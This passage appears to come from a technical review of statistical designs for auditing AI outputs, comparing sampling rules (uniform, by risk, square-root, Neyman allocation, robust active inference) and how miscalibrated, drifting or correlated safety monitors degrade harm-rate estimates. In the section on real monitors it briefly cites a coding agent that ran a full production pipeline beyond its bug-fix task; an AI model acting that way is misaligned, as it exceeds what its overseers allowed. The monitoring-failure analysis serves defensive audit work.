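Active inference can run into the same problem. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use the uncertainty score 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which amounts to sampling by risk when every predicted risk p is below 50%. Training a model to predict the absolute error, as they do for numerical outcomes, wouldn't help. With calibrated predictions, the average absolute error for a harm label is 2p(1 − p), which is also almost proportional to risk when harm is rare. Training the model to predict the squared error and then taking the square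 root of its prediction would give the right rule.

However, Zrnic and Candès also mix in uniform sampling:

π = (1 − τ) × (probability from the uncertainty score) + τ × (uniform probability).

They choose τ from past data when they have it, and set it to 0.5 by default when labels arrive one at a time. In the example, mixing with τ = 0.5 gives expected label counts of 373, 155 and 472, and reduces the standard error from 0.202 to 0.096 points. Even τ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.129. The uniform part keeps low-band weights below 2,000 instead of about 20,000, while the other part still moves hundreds of labels out of the low band. The default of 0.5 happens to be almost exactly the best value for this log.

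### The rules side by side

The table applies each rule to the example population with 1,000 labels. The figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a published study, and assume that the scores are calibrated.

| Rule | High | Middle | Low | Standard error (points) | Harmful outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.202 | 4 |
| By risk | 735 | 221 | 44 | 0.202 | 223 |
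| Half by risk, half uniform | 373 | 155 | 472 | 0.096 | 113 |
| Square root | 201 | 331 | 468 | 0.083 | 64 |
| Neyman allocation | 174 | 341 | 485 | 0.083 | 56 |
| Riskiest first | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | none for the whole log | 300 |

The uniform row is for a simple random draw, while in the other rows the auditor fixes the number of labels in each band. If the auditor also fixed the uniform sample at 10, 90 and 900 labels, its standard error would be 0.178 points, slightly lower than with sampling by risk.

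Labelling the riskiest outputs first gives only a lower bound on the harm rate. If the auditor picks at random within the high band, the labels show that harmful outputs in that band make up about 0.30% of the log, but they give no information about the 1,080 harmful outputs outside it.

The square-root rule and Neyman's allocation are equally precise here, but the square-root rule finds eight more harmful outputs because Neyman's allocation reduces the high band's share by the factor √(1 − p). Most auditors who want to estimate a harm rate could use either.

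### Tax audits: revenue against accuracy

The best evidence on combining the two goals comes from Henderson and colleagues' work with the IRS. They simulated audit selection on returns that the agency had already audited at random, so they knew what every audit would have found. Each year, a method chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, and the results arrived a year later. They started every method with two years of random audits and repeated the simulation on 20 random subsets of the data.

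Greedy selection audits the returns with the highest predicted yield and estimates the national average from the model's predictions. Another version replaces a tenth of these audits with random ones. Henderson and colleagues also designed a method called adaptive bin sampling, which works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much each audit would yield.
2. A formula stretches or flattens the differences between the predictions.
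3. The method groups returns with similar results into bins.
4. For each audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average from step 2, and then a return at random within the bin.
5. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator turns the results into a national average.

A setting in step 2 moves the method from nearly uniform sampling towards greedy selection, and each bin has a minimum sampling probability.

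The table shows total revenue over the nine years. Bias and spread (the standard deviation across the 20 repetitions) are percentages of the true average.

| Selection and estimate | Revenue | Audits finding under $200 | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, model estimate | $43.6M | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Greedy with a tenth random, model estimate | $41.3M | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random tenth only | $41.3M | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
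| Adaptive bins, highest revenue | $41.5M | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bins, less spread | $40.5M | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random | $12.7M | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Adaptive bins raised more than three times as much revenue as random selection, and their estimates had almost no bias, but the spread of those estimates was 1.7 times as large even in the steadier version. This fits the arithmetic for harm labels, since the method was tuned mainly to find large yields. Henderson and colleagues tried many other settings and could reduce the spread further by giving up more revenue.

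Model-based estimates do better when bias and spread are combined into a root mean squared error. The greedy method with a tenth of its audits random has an error of about 10%, compared with 15% for random selection and 25% for the steadier adaptive bins. Henderson and colleagues still consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses because they come with no guarantee. The researchers could measure the bias only because they knew the result for every return, and an auditor of AI outputs doesn't know the result for every output.

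A model is also likely to do worse on rare harms. In the tax data, 47% of random audits found at least $200, so 600 audits gave the model plenty of examples to learn from. At a harm rate of 0.408%, 600 random labels would contain only two or three harmful outputs.

The weakest estimate came from using only the random audits and ignoring the other 90%. An auditor who wants to both catch and measure harm should therefore combine all the labels in one weighted estimate. In the example, the auditor could allocate 750 labels by the square-root rule and add the other 250 to the high band, choosing outputs at random within each band. This would find about 123 harmful outputs, and weighting all 1,000 labels by band would give a standard error of 0.091 points. Both results are better than those of the half-and-half mixture.

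### Two tests on language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a language model answers questions by sampling in proportion to expected loss and reweighting the results. A surrogate model, which could be ten times smaller than the model under test, was given a few labelled examples and then predicted the answers to all the questions. The sampling favoured questions on which the two models' predictions differed or were uncertain. Across four text-classification datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, this reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling, and typically by 25–50%.

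These results are less relevant to rare harms than they seem. Berrada and colleagues reported the median squared error over repeated runs, which is largely unaffected by the rare large errors that make sampling by risk imprecise. In the example population, sampling by risk would cut the median squared error by about 80% compared with uniform sampling, but leave the average squared error unchanged. The four datasets they used were also much more balanced than the example population. Even in the least balanced, which contained posts from a white-supremacist forum, 11% of posts were hate speech, about 27 times the harm rate in the example.

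The method failed in one case, when the larger surrogate guided the evaluation of a 70-billion-parameter model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model was most confidently "wrong", 75% had an incorrect human label. The surrogate had given these reviews a low probability of being sampled, so the ones that did enter the sample had large weights. Removing reviews with very high losses solved the problem.

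An auditor can't use that remedy, because a missed harm also appears as a confident disagreement between the monitor and the labeller. It would be safer to have a second person check every low-band output labelled harmful, and there would be few of them. One mistaken harmful label in the low band adds about 0.19 points to the estimate under Neyman's allocation and about 2 points under sampling by risk.

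Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, studied models that write out their answers in full. A smaller model answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one band, and the rest go into four bands according to how much the answers vary. The method then sets the number of labels in each band in proportion to

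band size × (√(a(1 − a)) + 0.75),

where a is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the labels, and the 0.75 acts as a floor.

Matching the precision of a uniform sample took 15–28% fewer labels on the four benchmarks, with an average of 22.9%. The next table compares allocations on one benchmark, using the same bands and averaging over budgets of 50 to 800 labels.

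| Allocation | Mean squared error, uniform sample = 100% |
|---|---|
| Proportional to band size | 91.4% |
| Equal numbers per band | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of band size | 86.3% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The approximation achieved nearly all of the available gain, although differences of a few points may be noise. With 100 labels, it did better (80.7% against 85.7%) than the allocation based on the true standard deviations, which is the best possible in theory.

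The floor is very high and the square root can't exceed 0.5, so an output in the most uncertain band is at most 1.67 times as likely to be labelled as one in the most certain band. The ratio is 39 under the square-root rule in the audit example. Such a small difference in labelling rates suits benchmarks on which wrong answers are fairly common, and it explains why the savings are so much smaller than the 82% in the example. A floor of 0.75 in the harm audit would make the allocation close to proportional, so it would gain little.

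Liu and colleagues also tried adapting Berrada and colleagues' method, sampling individual questions in proportion to the smaller model's uncertainty. This didn't beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute the result to the importance weights, which grow very large when the smaller model is confident about a question that the tested model gets wrong. But their own estimator is also a Horvitz-Thompson estimator, with weights that vary much less, so the more likely cause is how steeply the sampling probabilities rise with uncertainty. Liu and colleagues judged all methods by the mean squared error over 3,000 runs, which counts rare large errors in full. This may partly explain why they found no gain where Berrada and colleagues found a large one.

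### Choosing a rule for a particular log

An auditor with labels from an earlier random audit can check which rule would have worked best. Each harmful output found in that audit has a known weight, w. If π is the inclusion probability that a proposed rule would have given it, then

(1/N²) × Σ w(1 − π)/π, summed over the harmful outputs found,

estimates the variance of an audit that used the proposed rule with independent draws. The calculation doesn't assume that the scores are calibrated, and the auditor can repeat it for the square-root rule, sampling by risk and any mixture.

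But one audit is rarely enough to choose a rule this way. Neyman's allocation puts 485 labels in the example's low band, where one output in 5,000 is harmful, so about nine audits in ten would find no harmful outputs there. The sum would then include nothing from the low band and would favour rules that hardly sample it. Choosing τ from past data, as Zrnic and Candès suggest, has the same weakness. Finding ten harmful outputs in the low band would take about 50,000 labels there. A company that labels thousands of outputs a day could collect those within weeks, but one that labels 1,000 a month would need more than eight years under Neyman's allocation.

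An auditor without that evidence has good reason to use the square-root rule with a floor. Giving the riskiest outputs a larger share of the labels makes sense if the company gets enough value from each extra harmful output it catches. In the example, moving 250 labels to the high band catches about 59 more harmful outputs and raises the standard error from 0.083 to 0.091 points. Restoring the original precision while keeping the new split would take about 210 more labels, so the company can compare their cost with the value of the extra catches.

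## When the monitor's scores are wrong

The square-root rule and Neyman's allocation both assume that the monitor's scores are accurate. Wrong scores don't bias a Horvitz-Thompson or difference estimate, but they can make it much less precise than planned. An attacker could exploit the monitor's errors, but those errors can greatly reduce precision even without an attacker. A monitor may be overconfident or out of date, or it may miss one kind of harm altogether.

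### Which errors cost precision

Each harmful output adds (1 − π)/π to the sum in the Horvitz-Thompson variance, where π is the output's inclusion probability. This term is about 1/π when π is small, so the monitor's errors increase the variance most when it gives a harmful output a much lower score than it gives other outputs of similar risk.

If the monitor understates every risk by the same factor, the factor cancels out of the square-root rule and the auditor draws the same sample as with correct scores. Overconfidence is therefore less of a problem for choosing what to label than it may seem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished work and predicted that 73% of it would succeed, when only 35% did, so they put the failure rate at 27% instead of 65%. The square-root rule would work just as well if they understated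 the risk in the same proportion on every task, but the two averages don't show whether they did.

Scores that are too high mostly waste labels. If 3% of the high band were harmful instead of 30%, Neyman's allocation based on the old rates would give a standard error of 0.077 percentage points, compared with 0.074 for an allocation based on the true rates and 0.117 for a uniform sample.

Real monitors make both kinds of mistake. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models rate the severity of failures planted in 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline. The reference severity was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, partly because the run had finished without errors. In another, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The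 reference severity was 2, but GPT-5.4 Nano gave it an 8. An auditor who sampled by these scores would waste a label on the token session, but would rarely draw the pipeline session and would give it a large weight if they did. The reference scores also came from language models, although they matched the researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand.

### Ten times more harm in the low band

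If 0.2% of the low band is harmful instead of 0.02%, the log contains 5,700 harmful outputs and the true harm rate is 0.57%, but the auditor still plans the sample using the old rates. Each of the 1,620 extra harmful outputs adds 999 to the variance sum under uniform sampling, about 1,855 under Neyman's allocation and about 20,450 under sampling by risk.

The table gives each design's standard error in percentage points, with 1,000 labels. In the last column, the monitor has stopped working and every band has the same harm rate, 0.408%.

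| Rule, planned on the old rates | Scores right | Low band ten times worse | Scores unrelated to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.202 | 0.238 | 0.202 |
| By risk | 0.202 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Half by risk, half uniform | 0.096 | 0.200 | 0.268 |
| Square root | 0.083 | 0.195 | 0.267 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.083 | 0.192 | 0.262 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 0.091 | 0.171 | 0.222 |
| Best allocation for the true rates | 0.083 | 0.170 | 0.202 |

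Neyman's allocation still beats uniform sampling after a tenfold error, though it saves 35% of the labels instead of 83%. It falls behind once the low band's harm rate reaches 0.46%, about 23 times what the scores imply. Sampling by risk merely matches uniform sampling when the scores are right, so any extra harm in the low band makes it worse than uniform sampling.

A half-and-half mix of Neyman's allocation and uniform sampling is only 0.008 points less precise than Neyman's allocation alone if the scores are right, and after a tenfold error it is almost as precise as the best possible allocation. Even the severe case in Pinterest's drift simulation was milder than the last column.

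A human audit of GPT-5.5 shows that a badly chosen allocation can also give a less accurate estimate than random sampling on real data. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped the model's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark by the model's confidence and estimated its accuracy, 80.54%, from 200 labels. Equal numbers of labels per group gave a root mean squared error of 4.56 points. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8, and labels in proportion to group size gave 2.46. Neyman's allocation with the true standard deviations gave 2.41, so even a perfect allocation would have gained little. The bias was close to zero for every allocation.

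### What a floor guarantees

An auditor can limit the damage without knowing where the monitor is wrong. Suppose they spread a share λ of the budget uniformly over the log and use the rest however they like. Every output then has an inclusion probability of at least λn/N, where n is the number of labels and N the number of outputs. Since (1 − π)/π is less than 1/π, which is at most N/(λn),

variance ≤ (1/N²) × Σ y × N/(λn) = θ/(λn),

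where θ is the true harm rate. With the same budget, uniform sampling has a variance of θ(1/n − 1/N), or about θ/n when the auditor labels a small part of the log. The variance is therefore at most about 1/λ times that of uniform sampling, however wrong the scores are. The standard error is at most 1/√λ times as large, which is 1.41 times for λ = 0.5 and 3.2 times for λ = 0.1. The same argument works for the difference estimator, with (y − f)² in place of y.

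Under Neyman's allocation, outputs in the low band are 54% as likely to be sampled as under uniform sampling, and this ratio is higher for all other outputs. The variance therefore can't exceed 1.9 times that of uniform sampling. Under sampling by risk, the low band's ratio is only 4.9%, and the limit on the variance is about 20 times that of uniform sampling.

The floor also has a limited cost when the scores are good. Because 1/π is a convex function, the variance of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the variances of its two parts:

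variance of mixture ≤ λ × (uniform variance) + (1 − λ) × (variance of the other rule).

So a mixture is always at least as precise as the worse of its two parts, and it is often much more precise than this bound. With correct scores, the half-and-half Neyman mixture has a standard error of 0.091 points, compared with a bound of 0.154.

### Robust active inference

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, keep the difference estimator but let the data decide how far to move towards uniform sampling, instead of defaulting to a uniform share of 0.5. Their method works as follows:

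1. Start with an active sampling rule, which favours outputs whose predictions seem likely to be wrong.
2. Define a path from this rule to uniform sampling. A number ρ marks the position on the path, from 0 (fully active) to 1 (uniform), and every point uses the same budget.
3. Estimate the squared prediction error of each output from past data or from a first batch of labels, called the burn-in.
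4. Try many values of ρ and choose the one with the smallest sum of estimated squared error divided by inclusion probability.

The path can take several forms. The linear path is the mixture that Zrnic and Candès used, with ρ as the uniform share. The geometric path raises the active probability to the power 1 − ρ and rescales the result to fit the budget. If the active probability is proportional to risk, ρ = 0.5 gives the square-root rule. Li and colleagues got their best results with the geometric path and recommend it as a default. However, an output with a score close to zero can keep a tiny inclusion probability at any ρ below 1, so an auditor who uses this path should add a floor separately.

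Step 4 needs information that the sampling rule doesn't already contain. Li and colleagues prove that if the active probabilities are proportional to the estimated errors, the method always sets ρ = 0. An auditor who used the monitor's scores for both the probabilities and the error estimates would get no protection from the monitor's mistakes.

They therefore add a worst-case version. It assumes that the true squared errors may differ from the estimated ones by a list of amounts ε, one per output, and limits the square root of the sum of their squares to a number c. It then chooses the ρ that gives the lowest variance under the most damaging ε. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the worst case adds

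c × √(Σ 1/π²)

to the sum in step 4. This penalty grows quickly if some outputs have very small inclusion probabilities, so a larger c moves the design towards uniform sampling.

In the example, a tenfold error in the low band adds 0.0018 to the expected squared error of each of 900,000 outputs, so c is about 1.7. With that c and the geometric path from sampling by risk, ρ is about 0.7, and the high band gets 70 labels, the middle 227 and the low 703. The standard error is 0.094 points if the scores are right and 0.172 after the tenfold error, nearly the same as for the half-and-half Neyman mixture.

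Li and colleagues say that robust sampling is never worse than uniform sampling, but their theorem applies only to large samples and requires the chosen ρ to converge to the best one. To ensure this, they assume that the error estimates converge to the true errors, that only one value of ρ is best, and that the inclusion probabilities stay above some positive minimum. The first assumption is hard to meet if a monitor misses a rare kind of harm. They acknowledge that badly wrong error estimates could make the design worse than uniform sampling. The worst-case version reduces this risk, but it is sensitive to the choice of c.

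The experiments used 500 trials on the Pew Research Center's 2020 post-election survey to estimate approval of a presidential candidate's messaging. They expressed precision as the number of uniformly drawn labels needed for an equally good estimate. With a prediction model trained on little data, plain active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and its precision varied much more between trials. Robust sampling was more precise than both. Active sampling was also less precise than uniform sampling when the burn-in was too small to estimate the errors well, but gradually overtook it as the burn-in grew. The 90% intervals reached their target coverage with all three methods.

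The results were similar for census data on age and income and for three text-labelling tasks, including one to estimate the share of headlines containing misinformation. For the text tasks, active sampling relied on GPT-4o's stated confidence, which was often too high, and frequently produced wide intervals. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative.

Li and colleagues give figures for an artificial dataset with 7,000 data points and 1,400 labels. The estimated errors were half their true average in one region and a quarter too high elsewhere. Active sampling did only as well as uniform sampling with 1,213 labels, a loss of 13%. Robust sampling did as well as uniform sampling with 1,491 labels, a gain of 6.5%.

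Harm audits have much less information for choosing ρ or c. Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation, which tests different values on labels held back from the fit. A uniform burn-in of 500 outputs from the example log would include about 450 from the low band. Even if that band were ten times worse than believed, 41% of burn-ins would contain no harmful output from it, and cross-validation would then favour relying on the scores. Choosing c based on how large an error in the scores the audit should withstand would be safer.

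### Catching harm with an unreliable monitor

An auditor who only wants to catch harmful outputs can tolerate much larger errors in the scores. Labelling the highest-scoring outputs finds more harm than labelling at random as long as harm is more common among them than in the rest of the log. In the example, 0.11% of the outputs outside the high band are harmful, so the high band's true rate would have to fall from 30% to below 0.11% before random labelling caught more.

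*Proxy Confidence* (2026) used a second model's confidence to choose one of an AI agent's tool calls to review in each session. Reviewing that call repaired a deliberately inserted error 92% of the time on one benchmark and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for a random call. But on a third benchmark, AppWorld, the confidence signal had an AUC of 0.39–0.47, no better than chance. A ranking that works on one kind of task may not work on another, so auditors can't assume it will.

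*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. Its method adjusts the threshold for review as results arrive, so that at most a chosen share of errors escapes review, apart from a small excess that shrinks over time. The guarantee assumes that the reviewer is always right. With useless scores, an auditor has to review about 90% of all outputs to catch 90% of the errors, which is impossible with a budget of 1,000 labels for a million outputs.

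Adding a second monitor may help less if it comes from the same company as the first. Apollo Research found that models from the same company often misjudged the same sessions. The correlation between their errors was as high as 0.78 for Anthropic's Claude models and 0.76 for two of OpenAI's GPT models. Averaging models from different companies worked better because their errors partly cancelled. Models also differed in which failures they judged well, and most had the hardest time with instruction-following failures. An auditor could label more of the outputs on which monitors from different companies disagree, but would still need a minimum sampling rate for all other outputs to have a chance of finding harms that every monitor misses.

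### Drift in deployed monitors

A monitor that was accurate at launch can get worse as users, topics and the audited model change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody collects labels.

The classifier's own confidence may not fall much either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. They added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. A change of about 2% reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on confidence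 to reveal a failure. The experiment doesn't measure how often deployed monitors fail, because real updates may change embeddings in other ways, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Leong, 2026), most drift detectors track the inputs, the classifier's scores or a label-free estimate of accuracy. Leong tested one that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set. It detected 86.8% of the shifts he constructed, but false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic unless he recalibrated it. The shifted data were mostly harmful prompts and the reference data were benign, so the test shows that the tool detects a change in scores but not whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

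A tool of this kind would miss the tenfold error in the example. The extra harmful outputs still score 0.02%, so the distribution of scores doesn't change. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, includes a separate signal for the risk of missed harm. When labels are late, it can use substitutes such as delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words. These could reveal some missed harms, but only if they can detect what the monitor missed.

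*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a few true labels in each period to correct a larger number of predicted ones. The system raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The auditor chooses the maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm, and that limit holds however inaccurate the predicted labels are. But an average since launch responds slowly to change: if the harm rate rises by 0.16 points after 11 months, the average in month 12 rises by only about 0.013 points.

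An auditor could instead count the harmful outputs found in the low band. Neyman's allocation provides 485 low-band labels per audit, or 1,455 over three monthly audits. The chance of finding two or more harmful outputs among those 1,455 is about 3.5% if the monitor is calibrated, and 79% if the band's rate of harmful outputs is ten times what the scores imply. Finding two in three months would therefore be a good reason to move labels towards the low band.

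Improvements in the audited model can also make a good monitor look bad. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied monitors that each check one requirement of several. Let q be the share of failures that break only some other requirement. The AUC of the monitor, measured against success on all requirements, is then

(1 − q) × (AUC on its own kind of failure) + q × (AUC on other failures).

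As the model learns to meet the monitor's requirement, q rises and the remaining failures are ones the monitor was not designed to detect. In a test with maths problems, a monitor checked whether answers were in the required format. Training raised q from 0.16 to 0.96, and the monitor's overall AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although its AUC on format failures was still 0.995.

Retraining the monitor in response to such a fall can make it worse, because recent outputs contain few examples of the failure it should detect. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each monitor on its own kind of failure and keeping old examples in the training data. For example, an auditor testing a monitor that covers only leaks of personal data should ask labellers to record the type of each harm.

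### How many pilot labels are enough

To decide how far to depart from uniform sampling, an auditor only needs evidence that the low band's harm rate is below the point at which their chosen design does worse than a uniform sample, not a precise estimate of the rate. If m randomly chosen low-band outputs are all harmless, the band's harm rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence.

In the example, Neyman's allocation beats uniform sampling until the low band's harm rate reaches 0.46%. About 655 low-band labels, all harmless, would be enough to rule out a higher rate. Two earlier audits with 485 low-band labels each would provide these without a separate pilot. The half-and-half Neyman mixture needs only about 250 because it beats uniform sampling until the rate reaches 1.2%. Ruling out a tenfold error would take about 1,500 harmless labels. No realistic pilot could justify sampling by risk,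 because it would have to show that the low band's rate is at most 0.02%. These figures assume that the high and middle bands' rates are correct, but a pilot can check those with far fewer labels because harm is more common there.

An auditor with no low-band labels should start with the half-and-half mixture and move towards Neyman's allocation as more low-band outputs are labelled harmless. They should collect fresh low-band labels after each major update to the audited model or the monitor, because the old ones may no longer apply. If one of the 655 labelled outputs is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the band's rate is about 0.72%, which is too high to rely on Neyman's allocation but low enough for the mixture.

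## Whether reweighting costs precision

Wang and colleagues proved that weights make the coefficient estimates in a correctly specified regression less precise. A harm rate is instead an average over one particular log, and leaving out the weights biases the estimate. Under Neyman's allocation in the example, about 56 of the 1,000 labelled outputs would be harmful. The unweighted share would be 5.6%, about 14 times the true rate of 0.408%, and more labels wouldn't bring it any closer.

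The main alternative to a weighted estimate is a model-based one. The auditor fits a model to the labels without weights, predicts the chance of harm for every output in the log, and averages the predictions. This can be more precise, but the extra precision comes from assumptions about how harm relates to the features.

### Coefficients and rates

Weighting protects coefficient estimates against a wrong model but can make them less precise. Breslow and Wellner (2018) acknowledge in *Weighted Likelihood for Semiparametric Models and Two-phase Stratified Samples* that weighted fits are sometimes seriously inefficient.

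Chen, Slone and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised raking and stabilised weights for regression modelling in two-phase samples*, study a compromise called stabilised weights. If the regression model is correct, multiplying the weights by any function of the model's features doesn't bias the coefficients, so a statistician can choose the function that makes them most precise. Let e be the difference between an output's label and its predicted chance of harm, w its weight and x its features. The best multiplier, which Skinner and Mason derived in 2012, is

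multiplier ∝ (expected value of e² given x) / (expected value of w × e² given x).

If selection depends only on x, all outputs with the same x have the same weight, w. The multiplier is then 1/w, so every stabilised weight equals 1 and the fit is the same as the unweighted one. If selection also depends on something outside the model, the multiplier cancels only part of the weight.

Estimating a harm rate is the same as fitting a regression with a constant and no features. The multiplier is then the same for every output, so the rule leaves the weights in their original proportions, even though it removes them when estimating a coefficient.

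### The best possible precision without a model

An auditor who assumes nothing about harm has two sources of information. The monitor's verdicts on the whole log show how common each verdict is, and the human labels show how often outputs with each verdict are harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why tuned prediction-powered inference reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance when the auditor picks the outputs to label at random and the verdicts are yes-or-no.

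The theory that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed in 1994 extends the result to unequal but known inclusion probabilities. The best estimator is the difference estimator, with each prediction equal to p, the true chance of harm given everything the auditor knows before labelling. With independent draws, its variance is

(1/N²) × Σ p(1 − p)(1 − π)/π, summed over all N outputs.

This is the efficiency bound, meaning that in large samples no regular estimator has a lower variance unless the auditor assumes something about how p depends on the features. An estimator is regular if a slight change in the true rates doesn't change how its errors are distributed. This condition excludes an estimator that always answers 0.408%, which has no variance but is right only for logs whose true rate is 0.408%.

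In the example, the bound for Neyman's allocation is 0.083 percentage points, which equals the standard error of the weighted estimate, so the weighting loses no precision.

Weights have a bad reputation partly because of surveys with missing answers. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) points out that weighting gives the most influence to respondents who resemble the people who didn't answer, which makes estimates vary a lot. But an auditor chooses the sampling probabilities and can avoid very small ones.

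Using a regression doesn't by itself exempt the auditor from the bound. Suppose the auditor fixes the number of labels in each band, fits a weighted logistic regression with the score as its only feature, and averages its predictions over the log. Fitting the intercept makes the weighted sum of the labels equal the weighted sum of the predictions, which is also the total of the predictions over the whole log. The average prediction is therefore exactly the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, however badly the regression fits. The two estimates differ only if the auditor drops the weights.

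### The price of trusting the monitor

Suppose the auditor labels no outputs in the low band and instead trusts the monitor's figure of 0.02%, adding the 180 harmful outputs it implies to the estimate. All 1,000 labels can then go to the other bands, with about 339 in the high band and 661 in the middle. If that figure is right, the standard error is 0.043 points instead of 0.083. A weighted audit of all three bands would need about 3,800 labels to reach the same standard error.

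If the low band's true rate is 0.2%, the estimate is too low by 0.9 × 0.18, or 0.162 points.

A milder assumption is that the log-odds of harm are linear in the log-odds of the score. The auditor labels outputs from all three bands by Neyman's allocation, fits the line without weights and averages its predictions. The low-band labels then influence the estimate, but the other bands' labels pull the line towards the monitor's scores. The table gives each approach's root mean squared error in percentage points. The last column is for the average of twelve monthly audits.

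| Estimate | Scores right, one month | Low band at 0.2%, one month | Low band at 0.2%, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, all bands labelled | 0.083 | 0.192 | 0.055 |
| Unweighted line, same labels | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.108 |
| Low band trusted, not labelled | 0.043 | 0.168 | 0.162 |

The figures for the line come from large-sample formulas. They are rough here because, even at the higher rate, a month's low-band labels contain only about one harmful output.

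In a single month, both model-based estimates are more accurate than the weighted one, even when the low band's rate is ten times what the monitor's scores imply. The weighted estimate is unbiased, but its random error is larger than the bias in the other two. In that case, averaging over a year makes the weighted estimate more accurate than both, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. Trusting the monitor is better for a single month until the low band's rate reaches about 0.25%, but for a yearly average only until it reaches about 0.053%, less than three times the monitor's figure.

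A company that needs one quick figure therefore has a reasonable case for using a model. The case is much weaker if the company tracks its harm rate over time, because an auditor who never labels the low band would miss any change there.

### Models that are nearly true

An auditor who uses the model and switches to weights only if a test shows that the model is wrong may miss errors large enough to matter. Lumley (2017), in *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples*, shows this for "nearly true" models, which are wrong by so little that even the most powerful possible test can't reliably reject them.

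Let σ² be the variance of the best model-based estimator, and σ² + ω² the variance of the best estimator that relies only on the known sampling probabilities. Let κ measure how easy the model's error is to detect, and let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how far the error lies in a direction that affects the estimate. In large samples, a slight error leaves both variances unchanged but gives the model-based estimator a bias of κρω. The mean squared errors are then

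model-based: σ² + κ²ρ²ω²

design-based: σ² + ω²

The model-based estimator loses its advantage once κρ exceeds 1. With ρ close to 1, this happens at about κ = 1, where a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the error only 26% of the time, compared with 64% at κ = 2. These figures are for a test designed to detect this exact error, and real tests do worse.

In the first of three simulations to check the theory, Lumley estimated the average of a normally distributed quantity from 10,000 units, where larger values were more likely to enter the sample. When the normal model was right, the weighted estimate had nearly three times the variance of the model-based one. Lumley then gave the distribution a slightly higher peak and thinner shoulders. The two estimates became equally accurate when the best test could detect this change only about half the time.

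The second simulation used a design from medical research in which researchers study every patient with a disease and a small share of healthy people. If a logistic model is right, the unweighted fit is the most precise way to estimate how a risk factor affects the disease. Lumley replaced the model's straight line with slightly curved or bent ones. Again, some of these changes could not be reliably detected but still cancelled the unweighted fit's advantage.

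*Combining multiple imputation with raking of weights* (Han, Shaw and Lumley, 2019) repeated the version with a bent line, using 10,000 people and about 110 cases. The weighted fit had a lower mean squared error than the unweighted fit once the bend was large enough, but even the best test would detect a bend of that size less than half the time. The paper also tested multiple imputation, which fills in the missing data several times from a model. When the imputation assumed normal distributions, its results closely matched those of the unweighted fit, and it had the same weakness when the model was wrong.

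Lumley's third simulation was a linear regression with 4,000 people, all of whom had a cheap, error-prone measurement. Lumley took the accurate measurement for everyone whose cheap measurement was extreme, and for 200 of the rest. Here too, a model error that tests couldn't reliably detect made the model-based estimator less accurate than a design-based one. But that design-based estimator also used the cheap measurements to adjust its weights, and the plain Horvitz-Thompson estimator was noticeably worse. Lumley calls the improvement from this kind of adjustment a "free lunch" in large samples because it needs no new assumptions. The difference estimator offers auditors the same benefit.

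These results are for errors in the worst possible direction, and a typical modelling error may do less damage. In an audit, though, the damage comes from an ordinary error, a monitor giving harmful outputs low scores.

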